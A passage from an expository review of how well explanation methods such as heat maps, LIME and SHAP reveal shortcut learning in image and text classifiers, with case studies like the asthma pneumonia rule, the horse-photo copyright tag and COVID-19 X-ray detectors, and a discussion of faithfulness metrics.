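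Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to judge from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty model. They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image as a shortcut. For each shortcut they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then judged explanations from the other 30, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

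The detector was right in 72% to 83% of cases for the flat shapes and 99% to 100% for the three-dimensional ones when it used heat maps from integrated gradients. With influential training images it was right in 68% to 89% of cases, and with concept scores in 57% to 74%. Most surprisingly, it identified the faulty model at least 98% of the time from heat maps of three-dimensional images that did not contain the shortcut and did not belong to the marked class. These heat maps showed nothing obvious that a person could have used.

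So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut that people cannot see in them. But the detector was trained using 70 models with the same shortcut it was meant to find, so the result does not show that it could detect an unknown one. An auditor who could build those models would already know what to suspect. Another limitation is that the normal models were trained on clean images, so the detector may have responded to the effects of training on altered images, whether or not the model relied on the alteration. Ruling this out would require models trained on images with the mark, but where the mark did not help predict the label.

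### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues trained such models for *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, which made it a clue to the class. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so by itself it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data.

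They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures. Their score fell to 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, which confirmed that they relied on it.

The researchers then prepared every test picture with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods. These included integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. LRP is the method that drew attention to a photographer's watermark in a well-known classifier of horse pictures. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each score and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels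 by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice as much importance as an average pixel. The ratios below are for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Watermark in training | AUROC, no watermarks in test | AUROC, watermark on half of each class in test | Ratio, integrated gradients | Ratio, LRP (αβ version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
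| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.44 | 3.18 |

The highest ratios came from networks trained without watermarks. An edge filter, which used no network, gave a ratio of 1.79.

Across all three kinds of network, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in a picture, largely regardless of what the network has learned.

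The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because it includes pictures without a watermark, for which the ratio was close to 1 regardless of training. The published means and standard errors suggest that training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. That is still of little use to an auditor, who usually has only one network and no balanced counterpart to compare it with. A network that relies on the watermark could produce a ratio of 1.9, lower than the 2.4 that could come from a network that was never trained on it.

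### Inverted colours and changes of lightness

To find out what the methods were responding to, Clark and colleagues reversed the way the computer stores colours, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant lightest. The pictures contained the same information as before, and newly trained networks performed about as well. But the SHAP method and one version of LRP now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. The other version of LRP and an older method called deconvolution still gave the watermarked areas more importance.

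The reversal is probably due as much to baselines as to what stands out. SHAP and integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros, which is a black picture under the usual coding and a white one under the reversed coding. Both methods score a pixel partly by its distance from the baseline, so a pale watermark gets a large score against a black baseline and a small one against a white baseline. An auditor who uses the software's default settings is therefore likely to notice pale shortcuts and overlook dark ones.

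The researchers found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole pictures, training networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Yet four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not it had been informative in training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue.

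### Are the watermark scores wrong?

A high score for the watermark can be correct. When half of the test pictures had the watermark, the AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87. Their output must have depended on those pixels to some extent, and a faithful explanation should show that, even though the watermark carried no information about the class. Networks trained on balanced watermarks showed no such drop, and they had the lowest ratios.

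This defence accounts for only part of the result. The watermark lowered AUROC by seven points in the networks that had learned to use it as a clue and by three in those trained without it, yet the first group had lower ratios. AUROC is only a rough measure of how much a network depends on the watermark, because it reflects only how the network ranks cats against dogs. Comparing each network's output on every picture with and without the watermark would be a better test.

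Ignoring the sign of the scores may also have hidden a real difference. The watermark's pixels should mostly push the output towards "dog" in a network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, while their positive and negative scores may offset each other in a network that has learned to cancel it out. Without the signs, the two cases look alike. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that after they randomised a network's weights, its integrated-gradients maps still resembled the originals if one ignored the signs, but the rank correlation of the signed maps dropped to about zero. Adding up the signed scores over the watermark would be an easy way to check for this difference.

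Neither objection helps someone who reads a heat map in the usual way, by looking for bright areas. A bright watermark may mean that the network uses it as a shortcut, cancels it out, or was never trained on images containing one.

A more demanding test is whether a method's scores rise as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%, and measured the classifier's resulting loss of accuracy. Scores from the paper's own concept-based method tracked this loss closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets. A rival method had a correlation of −0.84 on one of the datasets, where its weights became arbitrarily large once the shortcut had displaced the real features. Concept-based methods can therefore differ as much as heat maps do, and a test on one model that relies fully on the shortcut might not reveal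 the difference.

### Planted words in text

With text, researchers can count how many of the highlighted words belong to the shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and in online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. In some datasets a single planted word determined the label. In others the label depended on two words, either because one counted only if the other was present or because their order mattered.

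The researchers checked in two ways that their models relied on the planted shortcut. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts classified at least 99.7% of new altered texts correctly. Networks trained only on ordinary texts classified 50% of the altered texts correctly, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the correct labels.

For each method, the researchers then worked out what share of the top-ranked words belonged to the shortcut, looking at the top word for one-word shortcuts and the top two for two-word shortcuts. The table gives the range over three datasets for BERT, a pretrained language model, and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word:

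| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

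These networks represent each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient has many values per word, which the analyst has to reduce to one. Treating the values as a vector and taking its length found nearly every planted word in BERT. Taking their average missed more than half of the planted words, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. A developer might easily choose either method without much thought.

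The method that worked best for BERT did poorly on the LSTM, where it found about half of the words in two-word shortcuts, often ranking one word at the top and the other low. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word, was perfect on one-word shortcuts in the LSTM but unreliable in BERT. Integrated gradients also depended heavily on the baseline. Its score on BERT for word-order shortcuts in short film reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.14 when the researchers changed the baseline from one kind of placeholder word to another.

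A method that found one planted word may therefore miss a different shortcut, or the same shortcut in a different network. These results come from one training run per network, so some of the differences might change with retraining. The results also cover only missed shortcuts, because Bastings and colleagues scored the methods on networks that did rely on the planted words.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names, which are less conspicuous than made-up words. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, using data in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews, so someone skimming the data could easily miss the shortcut. Even so, replacing the actor in a test review with the one linked to the opposite sentiment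 cut accuracy from 77% to 44%. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the network misclassified every review that had the misleading name.

Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether each explanation method gave the planted name a higher score than a neutral name in the same review. LIME separated the two names better than integrated gradients did, and so did a new method based on attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information from one word to another. Switching off the heads that this method identified reduced the loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, so much of the shortcut's effect depended on them. But the researchers already knew to compare names. A developer who didn't know this would have had to notice one actor's name among all the other highlighted words.

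### Shortcuts that nobody has named

A heat map can highlight only what is in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not to the test photographs. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, to one of these mistakes, it could not reveal the square's influence because the photograph contained no square. They then traced the mistake to the training picture that had influenced it most and mapped which of that picture's pixels were responsible. This map showed that the network relied heavily on the red square.

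This method doesn't require anyone to suspect red squares beforehand, but it does require a mistake by the classifier to start from. The classifier may make few such mistakes on ordinary test data because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, test data often share the training data's shortcuts.

Other recent methods require someone to choose the suspected shortcut in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by their importance to the model, then compares this ranking with that of a second classifier trained to recognise a sensitive attribute. If the rankings are similar, the model may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

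*UNMASK* screens text classifiers using texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the model predicts the usual label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further. This works only if the data contain such exceptions. The cat and dog pictures had many, since 20% of the cats had the watermark, but the hand X-rays had none because the tag appeared in only one class.

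Many of the explanation methods highlighted the planted shortcut when it was visible and present in the input, so relying on a shortcut did not in itself make a model's explanations wrong. But heat maps often also highlighted the shortcut in models that did not rely on it, and they missed shortcuts that were spread over the background or absent from the picture. Explanations did worst when the auditor had no suspicion yet, which is when they would be most valuable. An auditor who already suspects the hospital tag can add it to some X-rays and count how many change class, as the experimenters did before they computed any explanations.

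## Shortcuts discovered in real classifiers

The hospital tag on the hand X-rays was easy to check because the experimenters had put it there. When nobody has planted a shortcut, someone first has to notice it. Researchers often call models that use unnoticed shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans could not answer when he could not see them. In the published cases, researchers sometimes found the shortcut through an explanation and sometimes used an explanation only to illustrate what they had already found with another test.

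### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that lowered their risk.

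In this case, researchers found the shortcut by reading the model. The project's logistic regression also had a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number. The weight accurately showed how the model used asthma, and it correctly reflected who had survived. In a talk called *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana described the unrepaired model as right for insurers and wrong for treatment decisions. Recognizing that difference required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, which could not be learned from the model's numbers alone.

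The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers inferred from the similar training data that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have checked this by switching each patient's asthma entry and comparing the outputs. But they rejected the networks mainly because other patterns might be hidden, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women.

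Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the data with a model that adds up separate risk curves for each feature. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommended further investigation before changing the model. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model might not fully remove the pattern, because wheezing, another of the 46 features, could partly take its place.

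### The photographer's mark on horse pictures

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But in heat maps made with LRP, the network's maps highlighted the horse, while the older model's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

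About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues tested its effect in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse that the older model had classified correctly, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

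The heat maps revealed a tag that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The edits were still needed to confirm that the classifier relied on it, because the controlled experiment with cats and dogs later showed that heat maps can highlight watermarks even in networks trained without them. Comparing the two models' maps of the same photograph gave better evidence than either map alone, but the researchers had used different versions of LRP for the two models.

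People can also miss a shortcut when they read heat maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes of object without noticing that the network was using the padding, the strips that software adds to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. They noticed the shortcut only after a program had sorted each class's heat maps into groups of similar maps, which left a person with a few groups to look at. When they changed how the software filled in the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

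### The husky and the wolf

Lapuschkin and colleagues mention the husky and wolf classifier alongside such discoveries, but Ribeiro and colleagues gave it its shortcut deliberately. To see whether people would notice that the classifier was bad, they trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier took for a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it took for a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations:

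| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but 12 students had thought of snow without them. Some of the others might have thought of it after a second look at the pictures, and the study had no comparison group to test this. The students also had both revealing mistakes in front of them, whereas someone checking a real classifier would have to find such mistakes first.

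### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

Most of the evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers came from tests on data from other hospitals. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. The reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

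A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate this AUROC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems.

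The pneumonia network's AUROC of 0.931 was inflated because the test mixed patients from two training hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Within each hospital, its AUROC was lower than the 0.815 it scored on patients in Indiana: 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

To test whether these different rates had caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of equal size from the same two hospital systems and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them:

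| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks scored on data from their own hospitals, which is strong evidence that they used the difference. The evidence that this made them perform worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

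Heat maps, which played a smaller part, showed that the network trained to recognise hospitals responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the study, shows similar maps for the disease predictions. In one correctly flagged case of pneumonia, the edges of the image counted most towards the diagnosis, while part of the visibly affected lung counted against it. Such maps are good illustrations, but they could not have shown how much of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital.

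A label may also matter less to a classifier than you would expect from its heat map. *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes a study of limb X-rays in which heat maps often highlighted the technologists' labels. The labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.638, so they carried some information about the diagnosis, but covering them raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857.

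Researchers found some other medical shortcuts without heat maps. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes models that relied on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, though doctors insert the drains after diagnosing it. Researchers discovered this by comparing results for different groups of patients. A skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe responded to the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers showed this by comparing its output before and after marking the same skin.

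### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative cases from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors from data collected in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negatives came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, would separate the classes.

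The problem again first became clear in an outside test, when the detectors performed very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images also did much worse elsewhere, even though their positive and negative cases came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The original detectors still did poorly when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling are a less likely cause.

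The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To find further differences, the researchers trained another network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added and removed markers.

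Finally, they edited a pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, to swap their markers. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size, none of the 1,000 swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. This confirms that the marker affected the predictions for those two images, but a single pair cannot show how often it decided the diagnosis.

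The outside test revealed the problem here, and the heat maps helped to identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues also explain that an outside test may miss shortcuts that work in every hospital, such as the patient's sex if more men than women test positive. They showed that a network can recognise sex from X-rays at new hospitals. The COVID-19 detectors could therefore have used this shortcut, but the result does not show that they did.

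According to DeGrave's later review, several groups that developed COVID-19 detectors had published between one and three heat maps each. Heat maps were the right tool, but they did not help these groups much because the groups looked at so few of them.

### Why a large weight on "Spielberg" can be faithful

When a classifier's features are words, its weights can be as easy to read as the asthma rule. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", a name that is more common in positive film reviews although it expresses no opinion.

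Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and 80 of the 100 reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. Naive Bayes, a simple linear classifier, weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive reviews to its frequency in negative ones. For "Spielberg" this is ln(80/20) = 1.39. If "slow" appears in 30 positive and 70 negative reviews, its weight is ln(30/70) = −0.85. A review that calls Spielberg's new film slow and contains no other informative words scores 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, so the classifier labels it positive.

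The weight of 1.39 is faithful because mentioning Spielberg raises the score by exactly that amount. It also reflects a real association between his name and the label in this dataset. The fault is in the model, which is supposed to score reviews on what the reviewer wrote but raises the score for the director's name.

A person can often spot such names in a list of large weights, but a long list takes time to check. Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using statistics developed to estimate treatment effects. Using this classifier to select features improved accuracy on the texts that spurious words had affected most.

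Neural networks have no single weight for each word, so researchers need other signs of shortcuts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at which words a network represents as similar. If "performances" is common in positive reviews, training can move its representation close to those of unrelated words that are also common there.

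Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on misleading words, and its accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on new web pages about atheism and Christianity. A version trained without many of those words scored lower on the posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

### Training on edited texts

Another remedy is to change the training data rather than the features. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik and colleagues had people edit texts just enough to change the correct label. An editor might turn praise for a Spielberg film into criticism but keep the director's name.

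In the example above, each of the 100 reviews that mention Spielberg would gain an edited copy with the opposite label. The name would then appear in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and its weight would fall to ln(100/100) = 0. The same would happen to a genre word such as "horror". Words that editors swap, such as "excellent" and "terrible", would keep their large weights.

Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A network given only the second sentence was right 69% of the time on the original data. The task should require both sentences, so this test exposed a shortcut without any explanation method. When the one-sentence network was retrained on original and edited pairs together, its accuracy fell to 44%.

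For models that saw both sentences, the accuracies were:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Including edited pairs in a training set of 8,300 lowered the score on the original test by four points and raised it by 20 points on pairs with an edited first sentence. Even training on 500,000 original pairs did not raise the score on those edited pairs as much. Some of the improvement may come from learning the editors' habits, because the edited training and test pairs came from the same process.

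Editing can also remove weights that a model should have. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only some of the genuine features. Suppose a review calls a film "excellent" and "gripping", and the editor replaces only "excellent". If editors always do this, "gripping" will appear equally often in both classes and its weight will fall to zero, like Spielberg's. The zero would accurately describe the new model, but a reader could wrongly conclude that "gripping" is unrelated to a reviewer's opinion.

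### Models trained without labels

Anomaly detectors learn from unlabelled data what normal cases look like, and flag unusual ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat maps of such models with outlines of the actual defects. Every model in the study sometimes flagged a defective item for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed from model to model. Combining the models reduced the problem. This evidence depends on the heat maps being accurate.

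*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports, using methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. Developers often build other systems on top of these models, so a shortcut in one could affect many classifiers. Checking a classifier's own training labels might not reveal the cause.

### Shortcuts that nobody noticed

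Published cases cannot show how often explanations find shortcuts, because the shortcuts that people missed are not in the record. Researchers also have little reason to publish heat maps that revealed nothing. In a talk about the pneumonia study, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns a neural network might contain that the readable rules had missed. Nobody can answer that from the asthma case, because it is a pattern the rules did reveal.

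The known cases probably also overrepresent shortcuts that people recognise once they see them, such as tags, tokens and names. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations in Radiology*, Mahmood et al. (2021) call the metal tokens on the chest X-rays obvious in hindsight. A slight difference in sharpness across a whole image would be much harder to notice in a heat map.

One way to look for less visible shortcuts is to test whether a network can predict something that the images should not reveal. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a study in which networks appeared to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. Another way is to build a detector for each suspected shortcut, though this finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether differences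 in sharpness or contrast alone could separate COVID-19 cases from other cases. They could in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

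## Checking explanations by changing inputs and internal activity

DeGrave and colleagues checked what the heat maps suggested by swapping the markers on two chest X-rays and running the detector again. Researchers have turned this kind of check into scores, which let them test the explanation of a single decision without first planting a shortcut. The scores are all meant to measure faithfulness, but they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

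### Three common tests

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being spam, and an explanation cites three of the message's words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when someone deletes the cited words. If the probability falls to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.60. Sufficiency is the drop when someone deletes all the other words instead. If the probability is still 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

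The third test, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a score. It treats the scores as predictions of how the output will respond to a chosen set of changes to the input:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If a word has a score of 0.40 but deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.10, that deletion contributes (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09 to the average. The weights of the bank's loan model have zero infidelity for the model's score because they predict the effect of every change on that score exactly.

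An explanation that cites the whole message does well on the first two tests, so researchers compare explanations of the same length or average the results over several lengths.

### Opposite verdicts

Imagine a mail filter that flags a message if it contains the word A or the word D, unless it contains B without C. A message containing all four words arrives, and the filter flags it. One explanation cites A and another cites C:

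| Cited word | Keep only that word | Delete only that word |
|---|---|---|
| A | flagged, so A passes | still flagged because of D, so A fails |
| C | not flagged, so C fails | not flagged because B is now without C, so C passes |

Both explanations are right about the filter. A on its own is enough to get a message flagged, and this message would have got through without C. SHAP does not help choose between them, because it gives A, C and D the same score, 0.42 (and B −0.25), when the baseline is an empty message. No single word passes both tests, but an explanation that cites A and C together does.

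Such reversals do not require a rule with an exception. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the output. With all four present, the output is 20. They compare three sets of attribution scores, and use the two top-scoring features of each set for the tests of deleting and keeping:

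| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The scores in the first row (12, 3, 2 and 1) equal the drops in output when each feature is removed on its own. But features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the other two, so keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1.

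The example proves that any two of the three tests can disagree, but it does not show how often they do for real classifiers. Shanklin and colleagues do cite an earlier study of heat maps by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, which also found that common tests do not measure the same thing.

Comparisons between explanation methods can also be unfair because some tests for language models remove more of a word the higher its score. If a method gives many words high scores, the test removes more of the text and may change the output more for that reason alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting the tests for the amount of information that each method's scores can be expected to remove.

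### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more careful measurement would not end the disagreement, because the tests measure different quantities. They advise first deciding what the explanation is supposed to show about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to testing that, and how to combine the results. These decisions depend on the explanation's purpose and on any rules that govern it, such as those requiring US lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

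For the mail filter, a sender who wants to know which word to remove should use the deletion test, which picks C. Someone who wants to know what is enough to get a short message flagged should use the keep-only test, which picks A. An engineer who wants to predict the effects of many edits needs infidelity, but still has to choose which edits to test. If they delete one word at a time, a score of 1 for C and 0 for the other words predicts every result correctly. If they delete two at a time, those scores are wrong for two of the six pairs. Deleting A and D removes the flag although the scores predict no change, and deleting B and C leaves the flag in place although the scores predict its removal.

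This advice is sensible, but it will not always lead to one test. In their own lending example, Shanklin and colleagues leave open how much to attribute to each feature when features act together. Requiring companies to name and justify their test before seeing the results would still help. Otherwise a company could try several tests and report the one that its explanations pass.

### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

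Software cannot remove a pixel from a picture, so it usually paints the pixel black or grey. In a text, it may replace a word with a placeholder. Few training inputs look like this, so the classifier's output may change because of the replacements themselves rather than the loss of the original pixels or words. Interventional SHAP has the same problem when it combines feature values that never occur together.

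*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An explanation that correctly highlighted the tumour could therefore have scored badly on a keep-only test. Blacking out parts of the scans mostly shifted the network's answers towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central areas where a tumour was most likely to be.

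The network's output depends on the blacked-out areas in the sense that blackening them changes it. But this shows how the network reacts to black squares, which is not what a doctor wants to know when asking why it found a tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They fit a linear formula to predict the network's answer to the original input from its scores for an altered version. With two classes, the formula has only six numbers to fit, so this takes much less computation than retraining. LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected network then did better on a sufficiency test.

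That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula learns to keep the original answer when features are missing, which directly raises its score on the sufficiency test. It also learns from scans that are missing the tumour, where a change of answer would be correct, so it could hide some of the network's dependence on the tumour.

### Retraining after removal

An older solution is to train a new classifier on inputs with missing features, so that it learns to handle them. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. The tester uses an explanation method to rank the features of every input, replaces the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value, trains a new classifier on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does when the tester removes random features instead, the explanation method has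 found features that matter.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the label. The explanation determines where the gaps are, so their positions may reveal an input's class to the new classifier. They also point out that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining.

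This last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to know what a model depends on. The bank model described earlier uses only one of two copies of a column. If the tester removes that copy and retrains, the new model can switch to the second copy and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation fails the test. ROAR shows whether the removed features carried information about the label that the remaining ones lack, which is a fact about the data. A later version ranks the features again after each round of removal, so it would remove the second copy next, but it still tests retrained classifiers.

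### Training the model on altered inputs

Madsen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the classifier, a pretrained language model called RoBERTa, to handle missing words before they tested explanations. They left half of the training texts complete and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. To test an explanation method, they hid the most important words step by step, recalculating the importance scores each time, and compared the classifier's performance with its performance when they hid random words. They also used a statistical test to check whether the altered texts were still unusual inputs for the network.

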